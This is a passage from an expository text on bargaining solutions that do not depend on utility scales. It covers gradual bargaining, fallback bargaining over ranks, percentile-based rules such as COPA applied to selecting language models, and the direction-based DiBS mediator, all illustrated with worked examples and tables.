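Suppose we replace Ann's utility u₁ with v₁ = s(u₁), where s is a smooth function whose slope is always positive. Over a very short interval, the graph of s is almost a straight line, so s is almost an affine transformation. A small increase in u₁ raises v₁ by about s′(u₁) times as much. This factor changes as Ann's utility rises, but at each moment it is only a change of unit, which does not affect the solution.

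The chain rule makes this exact. The partial derivative of T with respect to v₁ is T₁/s′(u₁), so on the new scale the equation becomes

dv₁/dt = s′(u₁)/(nT₁) = s′(u₁) × du₁/dt.

This is the rate at which s(u₁) changes when u₁ follows the original path. So Ann and Ben reach the same physical agreements at the same times on both scales.

The same argument applies to any rule that improves a decision through a series of small changes. The gradient of a party's utility shows how that utility responds to each possible small change. Replacing u with s(u) multiplies this gradient by the positive number s′(u), just as changing the party's unit would. If neither the direction nor the length of a step depends on anyone's unit, the rule takes the same step on both scales. The next step then starts from the same decision, so the whole path stays the same. Some methods for training machine-learning models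 on several tasks use this kind of bargaining at each step.

The argument has three conditions:

- The slope of s must be above zero. The cube of a utility is an increasing transformation, but its slope is zero at u = 0, so the gradient disappears there, and with it the information about which changes the party prefers. Samet and Safra exclude such cases by defining order-preserving transformations as functions with a strictly positive derivative.
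- The calculation must be exact. For example, if a program adds a small constant to a gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero, the constant matters more on a scale where the gradient is short.
- The steps must become vanishingly small, unless the rule is already exact for larger ones. A rule that uses only the gradients at the current decision can be exact for steps of any size, because the chain rule holds exactly at a single point. Nash's rule compares utilities across a whole step, so a curved scale can affect its result.

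The table shows how much this matters when Ann's utility is the square root of her amount. One unit of the good arrives in equal instalments, and Ann and Ben apply the same rule after each instalment, using their last agreement as the disagreement point.

| Number of instalments | Ann's amount under Nash's rule | Ann's amount under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.422 |
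| 4 | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.468 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.496 |

If Ann's utility equals the amount she receives, both rules give her exactly half, however many instalments there are, because every Pareto surface is a straight line.

### Bargainers who look ahead

In the derivation from Nash's rule, the parties treat each small gain as if nothing else were left to negotiate. People who know they will negotiate further gains might bargain differently. Rocheteau, Hu and colleagues (2018) study this in *Gradual Bargaining in Decentralized Asset Markets*, using a game between a buyer who holds assets and a seller who can produce a good.

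The buyer's assets come up for negotiation in equal slices, one per round. The players take turns making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with one offer per round. If the other player rejects it, that slice stays unsold, but earlier deals still stand. Both players know how many rounds remain and reason backwards from the last one. As the slices become smaller, the players' gains approach the path given by O'Neill and colleagues' equation. The limit is the same if the players make alternating offers within each round, with a small risk that the round ends without a deal. So the path does not depend on the players being short-sighted, at least in this kind of trade.

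### The price is dependence on the agenda

The solution does not depend on how fast the feasible set grows. If the good arrives slowly at first and quickly later, Ann and Ben still get half each. But two agendas that pass through different feasible sets can lead to different outcomes, even if they end with the same set.

Suppose the good arrives steadily, but Ben needs equipment to use it, and the equipment improves over time. At time t, he gets only a fraction t of the full value of his amount. If Ann has x, Ben has t − x, and the utilities are u₁ = x and u₂ = t(t − x). At t = 1, the equipment is complete, and the feasible set is the same triangle as before.

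If Ben's utility stayed the same, Ann's could rise at the rate 1 + u₂/t². If Ann's stayed the same, Ben's could rise at the rate 2t − u₁. Each person gets half of their maximum rate:

du₁/dt = ½(1 + u₂/t²) and du₂/dt = ½(2t − u₁).

Starting from zero, the solution is u₁ = 2t/3 and u₂ = t²/3. Ann gets two thirds of the good and Ben one third, although the equation gave them equal amounts when Ben had working equipment from the start. Ann gains because better equipment makes the amount Ben already has more valuable, and the equation treats this improvement as a joint gain, which Ben has to share with her by accepting less of the good.

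If the equipment gives Ben a fraction tᵏ⁻¹ of the full value at time t, Ann ends up with k/(k + 1) of the good. Nash's rule gives her the same share when her utility is xᵏ. An analyst can no longer change the division by choosing a scale, but someone who controls the agenda can produce the same range of divisions.

### What goes on the table first

Buyers and sellers may be able to choose their agenda. They can negotiate over the good one small portion at a time, agreeing on a payment for each, or over the money one small portion at a time, agreeing on how much of the good each portion buys. Both agendas end with the same feasible set.

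Suppose the next small amount of the good is worth 2 per unit to the buyer and costs the seller 1 per unit. If they slice the good, the equation puts the price at the midpoint, 1.5. If they slice the money, one unit of money could buy between ½ and 1 unit of the good. The equation again gives the midpoint, ¾ of a unit, so the price is about 1.33.

These differences add up over the whole trade. In their illustrations, Hu and Rocheteau (2020), in *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, use a buyer who values y units of the good at 2√y and a seller whose cost is y. Trading one unit produces the largest total gain, which is 1. The following table applies the solutions to a buyer with plenty of money and one with less:

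| What they negotiate | Gains of buyer and seller if the buyer has 2 units of money | Gains if the buyer has 1 unit of money |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once, by Nash's rule | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.41 |
| The good in tiny slices | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.46 and 0.46 |
| The money in tiny slices | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.77 and 0.22 |

Rocheteau and colleagues prove that, given the choice between the two gradual agendas, the buyer would slice the money and the seller would slice the good. Hu and Rocheteau consider only agendas that slice the good. They find that a buyer who is short of money prefers to negotiate everything at once, while the seller prefers to negotiate in tiny slices.

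Slicing the good gives both players equal gains, as Kalai's egalitarian rule does. That rule depends on the units chosen for each player's utility, but the gradual solution does not. Both players measure their gains in money, and as long as the buyer has money left, a payment transfers utility between them at a rate of one to one. Doubling the buyer's utility scale would change this rate, but the equation would still give the same price.

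O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given. When the parties have to choose it, they may disagree about it before they start on the issues. Hu and Rocheteau mention a 1990 model by Fershtman in which two players divide two pies, one after the other. Each player wants to begin with the pie that matters least to them and most to their opponent.

### How this fits with Shapley's theorem

Any ordinally invariant solution of this kind must depend on the agenda. If the final agreement between two people depended only on the final feasible set and the starting point, Shapley's theorem would rule out the solution.

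The agenda avoids the contradiction because rescaling the utilities changes its earlier triangles. The transformation from Shapley's proof, u₁² for Ann and 1 − (1 − u₂)² for Ben, moves the equal split to (¼, ¾) but leaves the final triangle unchanged. Halfway through the steady arrival of the good, Ann and Ben could each get at most ½ on the original scales. After the transformation, Ann could get at most ¼ and Ben ¾. The transformed agenda therefore differs from the original, and its path can end at (¼, ¾), which represents an equal split on the new scales.

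The earlier feasible sets link Ann's scale to Ben's, as Carol's utility did in the three-party case. For larger groups, Samet and Safra's solutions use weighted versions of the equation, with one party's utility in place of time.

Two other results concern rules whose outcome does not depend on the agenda. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) states Kalai's axiom of step-by-step negotiations for a feasible set S inside a larger set T. If the parties first solve S and use the result as the disagreement point for T, they must reach the same agreement as if they had solved T directly. Kalai used this axiom to characterize the rules that give parties gains in fixed proportions, which need comparable units. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (Ponsati and Watson, 1997) combines a different condition of agenda independence with efficiency, symmetry,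 scale invariance and a form of monotonicity that applies to each issue. Only Nash's rule satisfies all of these, and it depends on the curvature of utility.

Gradual bargaining is therefore easiest to defend when something outside the negotiation sets the agenda. Business partners who divide their profits every quarter have such an agenda, because the profits arrive in a definite order. An arbitrator dividing a single existing good would have to invent the earlier feasible sets, and could favour Ann or Ben by doing so.

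## Replacing utilities with ranks

Gradual bargaining needs a history of smaller feasible sets, which many problems lack. Another way to obtain ordinal invariance is to count how many options each party prefers to a given one. If Ann prefers exactly two of the available options to a price of €300, then €300 is her third choice, and it remains so under any increasing change of her utility scale. A solution that uses only each option's position in each party's ranking is therefore ordinally invariant, even for two parties.

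### Falling back together

In *Fallback bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour (2001) describe a procedure in which each party starts by accepting only its first choice. If no option is acceptable to everyone, all parties add their second choices, then their third, and so on until they have an option in common.

Suppose Ann is selling something to Ben, and the possible prices are €500, €400, €300, €200 and €100. Both prefer any of these prices to no deal. In the first round, Ann accepts only €500 and Ben only €100. In the second, Ann also accepts €400 and Ben €200. In the third, they both accept €300, so that is the price.

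We can also find the outcome without running the procedure, by choosing the option whose lowest position in anyone's ranking is highest. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, credit Brams and Kilgour with proving that the two methods are equivalent. With two parties and no indifference, at most two options can tie.

The parties can also be the criteria that one person uses to judge options, such as apartments. De Clippel and Eliaz study the same rule as a model of this kind of decision.

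### Why a finite list escapes Shapley's proof

As the division into quarters showed, Shapley's proof does not work on a finite list, because an increasing function that maps five numbers onto the same five numbers must map each number to itself.

The argument depends on the list having a top and a bottom. Kıbrıs and Sertel show that on a list with neither, a rule that ignores the options' names selects either infinitely many options or only disagreement. Suppose the options are numbered by all the integers, positive and negative, and Ann prefers higher numbers while Ben prefers lower ones. Replacing each option with the next one up moves every option but leaves both rankings unchanged. If the rule selects option 0, it must therefore also select 1, 2 and all the others.

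### Which options should count

Kıbrıs and Sertel compare fallback bargaining with two variants that first shorten the list of options. One keeps only options that both parties find at least as good as no deal, and the other also removes inefficient options. In the table, Ann ranks the options 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, no deal.

| Ben's ranking, best first | Fallback over all options | Over options at least as good as no deal | Over the efficient ones among these |
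|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, no deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, no deal, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 3, no deal, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, no deal | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, plain fallback bargaining selects two options that Ben likes less than walking away. This is a serious defect if Ben is free to leave, and the first variant removes it.

The last row is harder to judge. Options 4 and 5 are inefficient there, because both people prefer option 3. Deleting them leaves options 1, 2 and 3, with 2 in the middle. Wilkie and Conley (2004), in *The Ordinal Egalitarian Solution for Finite Choice Sets*, require a solution to ignore inefficient options. They prove that this condition, together with efficiency, ordinal invariance and a symmetry axiom, characterizes their ordinal egalitarian solution. They adopted this condition after finding that no solution on a finite list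 can satisfy the axioms that Rubinstein and colleagues used for the Nash solution, which include independence of irrelevant alternatives. Those axioms remain incompatible even if lotteries over the list are allowed.

Kıbrıs and Sertel's axioms point the other way. They prove that fallback bargaining over all options is the only efficient rule that ignores the names of the options and of the parties and has two further properties. When the rule selects a single option, these are:

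- Monotonicity: if new options appear, and both parties prefer all of them to the old choice, both must end up better off.
- Preference replacement invariance: if both parties give the chosen option the same rank, and it then rises in one party's ranking without anything overtaking it, it remains the choice.

The only change between the first and last rows of the table is that option 3 rises to the top of Ben's ranking. A rule that ignores inefficient options then drops option 3 in favour of one that Ann prefers and Ben ranks fourth. This seems a worse fault than taking account of options nobody would choose, although doing so may let someone influence the result by adding such options to the list.

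*Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution and the Ordinal Interpretation of Gauthier's Arbitration* (Radzvilas, 2017) reaches a similar rule from moral philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier proposed minimizing the largest relative concession, with each person's utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Radzvilas instead defines a party's relative concession as the number of options it prefers to the agreement, divided by the number it prefers to disagreement. At €300, Ann and Ben each give up two of five options, so both concede 0.4. The rule selects the agreement at which the concessions are most nearly equal.

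Radzvilas shows that the rule is efficient, leaves nobody worse off than at disagreement, and gives the same result when inefficient options are added. These properties do not uniquely define the rule, since one that always gives Ann her favourite acceptable option has them too.

When two people share a cake cut into five pieces, the rule cannot choose between 3–2 and 2–3, because in both cases one person concedes 0.4 and the other 0.6. Under Wilkie and Conley's solution, a fair coin toss would decide, but Radzvilas objects that nobody can justify this without knowing how the two people feel about lotteries. Where lotteries are allowed, Radzvilas scores each one by the average number of preferred options a party gives up. This turns the ranks into a cardinal utility with equal gaps, so a coin toss between someone's first and third choices counts as exactly as good as their second, even though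 a ranking of sure options doesn't contain that information.

### The price is dependence on the list

Suppose someone adds €399 and €398 to Ann and Ben's list. Ann now ranks the prices 500, 400, 399, 398, 300, 200, 100, and Ben ranks them in the opposite order. These two near-copies of €400 raise the middle price from €300 to €398. Adding four near-copies of €500 instead, from €499 down to €496, would have raised it to €496.

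None of the axioms above prevents this. The new prices are efficient, so a solution that ignores inefficient options still counts them. Monotonicity does not apply, because Ben prefers €300 to all of them.

Removing options has the same kind of effect. If €500 and €400 disappear from the original list, fallback bargaining moves from €300 to €200, even though €300 is still available. Kıbrıs and Sertel report that every rule they compare, except dictatorship, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. No rule that treats Ann and Ben alike and always selects one price can avoid this. Because their rankings are opposite, swapping the two people is the same as reversing the list, and only the middle price keeps its place. Such a rule must therefore choose the middle price, which is €300 among the five prices and €200 among the lowest three.

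To merge near-copies before counting, an arbitrator needs to know how far apart the options are, which the rankings do not contain. Rankings alone cannot show that €399 is nearly the same as €400 and €300 is not. The problem does not arise if prices must be multiples of €100 for some outside reason.

### From ranks to percentiles

If Ann and Ben can divide a good in any proportion, each of them prefers infinitely many divisions to an equal split, so we compare fractions instead of counts. We draw a large sample of possible decisions and replace each party's utility for an outcome with the percentage of sampled outcomes that are worse for that party. We can then apply any standard rule to these percentiles.

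Suppose we sample many divisions, drawing Ann's share uniformly between 0 and 1. For a division that gives Ann x, about a fraction x of the samples are worse for her and about 1 − x are worse for Ben. Using these percentiles as utilities, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give an equal split. If Ann's utility changes from x to √x, the same divisions are still worse for her, so the percentiles and the agreement stay the same.

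Shapley's transformation does not change the agreement either. It maps the triangle of feasible utilities onto itself but moves the sampled points within it. An evenly spread sample becomes bunched, so the two problems are no longer identical once we include the sample.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule on percentiles

Engineers often have to choose a design by running a slow simulation that reports several conflicting measures of quality. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, propose treating each measure as a party and bargaining over percentiles. For a design x and a sample of N designs, they calculate

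rᵢ(x) = (number of sampled designs that do no better than x on objective i)/N.

They then choose the efficient design whose smallest rᵢ is as large as possible. On this scale, the ideal point is 1 for every objective, and they set the disagreement point at 0, the worst rank. Each rᵢ is therefore the fraction of the largest possible gain that objective i receives, which is what the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is meant to equalize. They call the result the copula-KS solution because a copula is the joint distribution of several quantities after each has been converted to percentiles.

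One test problem had two objectives and a sample of 5,000 designs drawn evenly from a square. The ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chose a different compromise after the first objective was replaced with its logarithm, while the percentile version chose the same design in both cases. That design ranked about 1,200th on each objective, so roughly 24 percent of the sample did better on each objective taken separately.

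They also tuned six settings of a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, including the number of filters and the length of training. The eight objectives were accuracy and a related error measure on three sets of data, plus training time and prediction time. Of the 150 configurations they tried, 94 were efficient, so listing them would hardly have narrowed the choice.

Estimating percentiles usually requires a large sample, but each configuration took up to half an hour to evaluate. Binois and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated the ranks from its predictions for thousands of untried configurations.

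The ordinary rule favoured faster networks with slightly worse accuracy. A few very bad networks had widened the scales so much that most differences in accuracy looked negligible. The percentile version chose a slower and more accurate network, because a small loss of accuracy meant falling behind many other configurations. Binois and colleagues consider this clearly the better choice. That seems reasonable if the very bad networks are irrelevant to the user, but differences between configurations do not necessarily matter just because many configurations lie close together.

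### Choosing among 2,148 language models

Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025), in *COPA*, use percentiles to choose among machine-learning models that already exist. For each model, let uₖ be the fraction of models that do better on objective k, so 0 is best. The user gives each objective a weight ωₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses a number p of at least 1. COPA selects the model with the lowest value of

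((ω₁u₁)ᵖ + … + (ωₙuₙ)ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is a weighted average of the ranks. As p grows, the worst weighted rank matters more, and in the limit nothing else matters. With equal weights, this limit is fallback bargaining between the objectives, apart from ties.

The weights have a clear meaning on this scale. If the first objective has weight 0.75 and the second 0.25, being in the top 25 percent on the first counts the same as being in the top 75 percent on the second.

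Javaloy and colleagues applied the method to 2,148 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models. They found 487 models among which every choice involved a trade-off between performance on six benchmarks and carbon dioxide emissions. The table shows what four methods selected when average performance and emissions had equal weight:

| Method | Base of the selected model | Average score | Emissions |
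|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw values | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 (top 1%) | 3.53 kg (top 87%) |
| Divide each objective by its maximum, then add | GPT-2 | 6.0 (top 91%) | 0.04 kg (lowest of all) |
| Analytic hierarchy process, an older decision method | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 (top 7%) | 0.62 kg (top 21%) |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 (top 17%) | 0.60 kg (top 18%) |

The first two methods weight the objectives equally, but one objective has almost no effect on their choices. COPA's choice ranks about equally well on both. Compared with the Falcon model, however, it scores 5.6 points lower on performance and emits about 0.02 kg less carbon dioxide. Many models have emissions in this range, so cutting emissions by 3 percent moves a model up by almost three percentage points in the ranking. Most users would probably prefer the Falcon model, which also has the better simple average of the two ranks.

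COPA also changes the results of research comparisons. In one experiment, researchers had compared 14 methods for training a network on five tasks. Researchers often score such methods by their average percentage improvement over a reference method. On one task, the reference method had almost no error, so small differences became very large percentages. As a result, the average ranked all 14 methods in the same order as that task alone. The method it ranked third came last under every version of COPA that Javaloy and colleagues tried, and the method it ranked sixth came first.

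The estimate of a percentile u from N independent samples has variance u(1 − u)/N. At the median, this gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point for 2,148 models, but 13 points for 14 methods. The formula covers only the error from having a small sample, not any error from sampling the wrong population.

### The sampling distribution takes over from the utility scale

When Ann and Ben divide a single good, equalizing their percentiles gives Ann the median of the sampled shares, because half of the sample is then worse for her and the other half is worse for Ben. If we draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and use t² as Ann's share, the median is ¼, so she gets that share. With tᵏ, she gets (½)ᵏ. An analyst can therefore obtain any division that gives both people something by choosing the sampling distribution, just as they can under Nash's rule by choosing Ann's utility scale.

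The choice of distribution can change the result without anyone intending it to. Suppose an engineer is tuning a learning rate, which controls how much a neural network changes at each training step, between 0.0001 and 0.1. One objective improves as the rate rises and another gets worse. The rate that puts both objectives at the same percentile is about 0.05 if the engineer samples rates evenly, but about 0.003 if the engineer samples their logarithms evenly, as is common.

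The distribution on a leaderboard depends on which models developers submit. Suppose they added 500 near-copies of an accurate model with high emissions. COPA's choice in the table would fall from the top 17 percent to the top 33 percent on performance, and rise from the top 18 percent to the top 15 percent on emissions. Equal weights would then favour a more accurate model with higher emissions, although no existing model had changed. Models that are not allowed to be chosen can also affect the percentiles of the others. In an experiment on fair classification, Javaloy and colleagues exclude models that exceed a limit on unfairness, but still count them when calculating the remaining models' percentiles.

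Binois and colleagues acknowledge that their solution depends on the distribution, but argue that the distribution is harder to manipulate than a utility scale. One objective can be rescaled without affecting the others, but changing the distribution affects all of them. To favour one objective, someone would have to add samples near its best design, and nobody knows in advance where that is when the simulation takes a lot of computation. When they repeated their two-objective test with eight very different distributions, the selected designs were fairly similar. The argument is weaker when the best options are obvious, as when people divide a good or haggle over a price.

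They recommend the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when the objectives are directly comparable, and the percentile version when all parts of the design space have roughly comparable effects on the objectives. But whether two effects are comparable in size can depend on the scale used to measure the objective. A design change that cuts an error from 0.02 to 0.01 has a much smaller effect than one that cuts it from 0.8 to 0.4, but on a logarithmic scale the two effects are equal.

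## Bargaining from preferred directions

Percentile methods compare each decision with a sample of others, so their outcome depends on how the sample is drawn. If decisions are points in a space, such as places on a map or amounts in a budget, a bargaining solution can instead use the direction each party wants to move and the party's distance from the decision it likes best. Neither the direction nor the distance changes when a party's utility is rescaled.

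In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Murthy and colleagues (2025) used this information to build the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS). It is meant for a mediator who does not know the parties' utilities. Some people know what outcome they want but can't put a number on it, and others want to keep the number private. When a language model bargains on someone's behalf, or an engineer writes a reward function by hand, the utilities do have numbers, but their scale may be distorted in unknown ways.

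### How the mediator moves the decision

Gupta and colleagues work with costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so each party wants its cost to be low. Let x be the current decision and ℓᵢ(x) party i's cost. The mediator knows two things about each party:

- its preferred state x*ᵢ, which is the feasible decision with the lowest cost
- its preferred direction at x, which is vᵢ(x) = −∇ℓᵢ(x)/‖∇ℓᵢ(x)‖.

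The gradient ∇ℓᵢ points in the direction that raises the cost fastest. The minus sign reverses it, and dividing by its length gives a vector of length one. At the preferred state, the direction is defined as zero.

The mediator starts from some decision and repeats the step

new x = x + α(‖x − x*₁‖v₁(x) + … + ‖x − x*ₙ‖vₙ(x)),

where α is a small positive step size. Each party pulls the decision in its preferred direction, with a strength equal to its distance from its preferred state. The decision comes to rest where the pulls cancel out. Since each pull is a gradient multiplied by a number, some weighted average of the gradients is zero there, so the resting point is Pareto stationary. If the costs are strictly convex, it is also efficient.

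Suppose Ann and Ben live at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long and have to decide where to put a bus stop. If x is the stop's distance from Ann's home in kilometres, Ann wants to minimise x² and Ben wants to minimise (x − 1)². Ann pulls the stop towards 0 with strength x, and Ben pulls it towards 1 with strength 1 − x, so each step changes x by α(1 − 2x). If the step size α is ¼ and the stop starts at 0.9, it moves to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on, approaching ½.

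A mediator can find the Nash solution with similar steps, but has to divide each party's gradient by that party's gain over disagreement, which gives more weight to parties that have gained little. DiBS instead gives more weight to parties that are far from their preferred states, and the mediator doesn't need to know anyone's gain.

Few people could name their preferred direction in a space with many dimensions. Gupta and colleagues therefore distinguish a direction oracle, which gives the mediator this direction, from a comparison oracle, which only answers whether a party prefers a proposed decision to the current one ("yes", "no" or "indifferent"). If the cost function is smooth, the mediator can estimate the preferred direction as accurately as necessary from comparisons alone, by proposing small changes in many directions. The mediator can also use comparisons to search for the preferred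 state.

### What directions cannot reveal

As in gradual bargaining, rescaling a party's utility with a positive slope changes only the length of its gradient, which DiBS does not use. The party's preferred state also stays the same, so with the same starting point and step sizes, DiBS takes the same path before and after the change.

To see how other rules respond, suppose that disagreement costs Ann and Ben 1 each, and that we square Ann's cost, so x² becomes x⁴. The rules then put the bus stop at these distances from Ann's home:

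| Rule | Ann's cost is x² | Ann's cost is x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | about 0.596 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | about 0.618 |
| DiBS | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the new cost, Nash's rule maximizes (1 − x⁴)(1 − (1 − x)²). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires x⁴ = (1 − x)², which simplifies to x² = 1 − x. Both rules move the stop away from Ann because squaring makes her cost of a moderate walk look smaller.

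In both versions, Ann always wants the stop closer to her home, and Ben wants it closer to his. A mediator who sees only these directions cannot tell the two problems apart, so any deterministic procedure must recommend the same place in both. Nash's rule chooses a different place in each version, as does Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so the procedure must fail to match either rule in at least one version. Gupta and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method that sees only directions can find either solution in every problem. Telling the mediator the preferred states would not help, because they are also the same in both versions.

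The example breaks one of the paper's assumptions, that all efficient decisions lie strictly inside the set of possible ones. Every point on the street is efficient, including both ends. Extending the street by a kilometre in each direction fixes this. Nobody wants the stop out there, so all the outcomes in the table stay the same.

### Distance takes the place of utility

DiBS does not measure how much a party gains, but it still has to balance one party's interests against another's. We can see how it does this when each party's cost depends only on the distance between the decision and its preferred state. The party then always wants to move straight towards that state. Multiplying this direction by the distance gives x*ᵢ − x, the whole arrow from the decision to the preferred state. With n parties, the arrows add up to

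(x*₁ − x) + … + (x*ₙ − x) = n(mean of the preferred states − x).

DiBS selects the mean because the pulls cancel only there. The result doesn't depend on how steeply each party's utility falls with distance, even if one party's falls a hundred times as fast as another's.

The mean of the preferred states also minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. In these problems, DiBS therefore gives the same result as a utilitarian rule that assumes everyone's utility is the negative squared distance from their preferred state. It still makes a comparison between people, because it treats a kilometre from Ann's preferred state as equivalent to a kilometre from Ben's, but it compares distances between decisions instead of utilities. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is justified because all parties share a decision space, while each party's utility may have its own distorted scale.

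A simpler rule adds the preferred directions without multiplying them by distances. Gupta and colleagues show that this rule is also unaffected by changes of utility scale, treats the parties symmetrically and reaches Pareto stationary points when it converges. But it cannot settle Ann and Ben's problem. At every point between their homes, the two arrows have length one and point in opposite directions, so they cancel and the stop stays wherever the mediator first put it. Two earlier direction-based methods, which look for changes that benefit both parties, also halt immediately because no such change exists.

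With three or more parties, the simple rule usually gives a definite answer. If each party's loss depends only on the distance from its preferred state, the unit pulls cancel at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the preferred states. When those states lie on a line, this is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median's fairness principle as "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

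We could also multiply each direction by the square of the distance, or by a higher power. All of these rules use the same information as DiBS and ignore changes of utility scale. Suppose Ann lives at 0, Ben at 0.2 and Carol at 0.7, and everyone wants the bus stop at home. The rules then give:

| Strength of each party's pull | What the outcome minimizes | Position of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Sum of distances | 0.2 |
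| Distance (DiBS) | Sum of squared distances | 0.3 |
| Distance squared | Sum of cubed distances | about 0.337 |
| Limit of ever higher powers | Largest distance | 0.35 |

The higher the power, the more the rule protects the person who is farthest away. Invariance does not determine how much protection Carol should get, just as it did not determine the value of α in Samet and Safra's family of solutions.

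Preferred directions contain more information when a decision has several dimensions, because they show how a party weighs one dimension against another. Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on x hectares of new park and y kilometres of new road. Ann wants neither and minds the road far more, so her cost is ½(x² + 20y²). Ben wants one hectare and one kilometre, and his cost is ½((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²). DiBS selects about 0.82 hectares of park and 0.18 kilometres of road, rather than the mean of their preferred states (0.5 of each), because Ann's preferred direction points mainly towards less road. Ben gets most of the park he wants, and Ann avoids most of the road. Multiplying Ann's cost by 1,000 would not change the result, but changing the 20 would, because it alters how she ranks combinations of park and road.

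### The outcome depends on how we describe the decision

Distances in the decision space depend on its coordinates. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing the size of a square playground. Ann wants none, and Ben wants one hectare (100 metres on each side). If the mediator describes the playground by its area, DiBS selects half a hectare. If the mediator uses the length of a side, DiBS selects 50 metres, which gives a quarter of a hectare. The possible playgrounds and both people's preferences are the same in each case.

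The mediator has written the area x as y², so the midpoint y = ½ corresponds to x = ¼. Writing x as yᵏ instead gives x = (½)ᵏ, so the mediator can produce any size strictly between Ann's preference and Ben's by choosing a suitable positive k. An analyst choosing a utility scale has the same freedom under Nash's rule.

When a decision has more than one dimension, even changing the unit of one dimension can change what DiBS selects. If we measure the road in hundreds of metres instead of kilometres, DiBS selects about 0.95 hectares of park and half a kilometre of road. The road becomes almost three times as long, although Ann and Ben rank the plans exactly as before. This happens because the unit affects both their distances from their preferred states and the direction in which each person's utility rises fastest per unit of movement.

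Neither change would affect an affine-invariant solution such as Nash's, because it uses only the utilities each plan gives. DiBS is not welfarist in this sense, so it can choose a compromise for two parties without contradicting Shapley's theorem.

A change of coordinates affects all parties at once, so nobody can stretch the scale for one party alone. The change can still favour one of them, as the playground example shows. DiBS is easier to defend if the decision has natural coordinates, such as positions on a map or sums of money in a budget. A plan that combines hectares with kilometres has no natural exchange rate between them, so the choice of units sets that rate.

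### Exaggerating a position

Gupta and colleagues argue for ignoring nonaffine changes of scale partly because parties may exaggerate their utilities to influence the outcome. Under DiBS, Carol gains nothing by claiming that a long walk is ten times as bad for her as it really is, but she can gain by lying about where she wants the bus stop.

If Ann, Ben and Carol report their true preferred states of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, DiBS puts the stop at 0.3. If Carol reports 1 instead, the stop moves to 0.4, which is closer to her home. Ben can respond by reporting 0, which moves it back to about 0.33. Ann already reports 0, the end of the street, so she cannot go any further. None of the three can then gain by changing their report, but the stop is still closer to Carol than it would be if everyone were honest.

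Only the length of the street limits Carol's influence. If she could report any number, she could say 1.9 and put the stop at 0.7. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the average "arbitrarily manipulable" because a single voter who knows the other reports can move it anywhere. If Carol answers questions instead of reporting a position, she can get the same result by answering as if she lived at the far end.

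The simple sum of directions avoids this problem on a street. It selects the median, 0.2. Carol cannot bring the stop closer by reporting any number above 0.2, and reporting one below it could only move the stop further away from her. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof in one dimension, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting the position they want. When the number of voters is even, the rule needs a suitable way to choose between the two middle reports.

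The geometric median does not have this property in two or more dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters, one of whom is so far to the right that their pull on the outcome is almost exactly horizontal. The three pulls have equal strength, so they cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. Another voter can slide the outcome along a line towards their true preferred position by reporting a false one. If that voter reports honestly, the outcome can be up to about 15 percent further from their preferred position than if they told the best lie.

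They also prove that this ratio has no upper limit across all possible sets of reports. Their construction uses a dishonest voter whose true position is in a very particular place, and other voters whose positions lie almost on a line. For large groups whose reports come independently from a well-behaved distribution, they derive a limit that holds with high probability. This is little help to a mediator with three or four parties. But even in a group that small, a minority of voters cannot move the geometric median wherever they like, although a single voter can do this to the mean.

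If the parties are objectives rather than people, nobody has a motive to lie about a preferred state, but the mediator may still get one wrong. When each party's cost depends only on distance from its preferred state, an error in one of n preferred states moves the DiBS outcome by 1/n of the error.

### Removing options and walking away

Gupta and colleagues prove that DiBS satisfies several axioms besides invariance. The order of the parties doesn't matter, because the update adds up their pulls. The researchers also state that DiBS satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if it has only one resting point.

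That result needs a further condition, because a preferred state is the best *feasible* decision. If the bus company rules out stops less than 0.4 kilometres from Ann's home, the middle of the street is still available, so independence requires the stop to stay there. But Ann's best remaining option is now 0.4, so DiBS moves the stop to 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1. As with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the solution can change when a party loses its best option.

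The assumption that efficient decisions lie strictly inside the feasible set excludes this example, since 0.4 is efficient and on the boundary. But the assumption also makes the axiom much weaker. If costs are strictly convex and the assumption holds before and after we remove options, all the original efficient decisions must still be available. They form a connected set, so a new boundary that cut through it would contain an efficient decision, which the assumption rules out. So in these problems, the result is only that removing inefficient decisions does not change the outcome.

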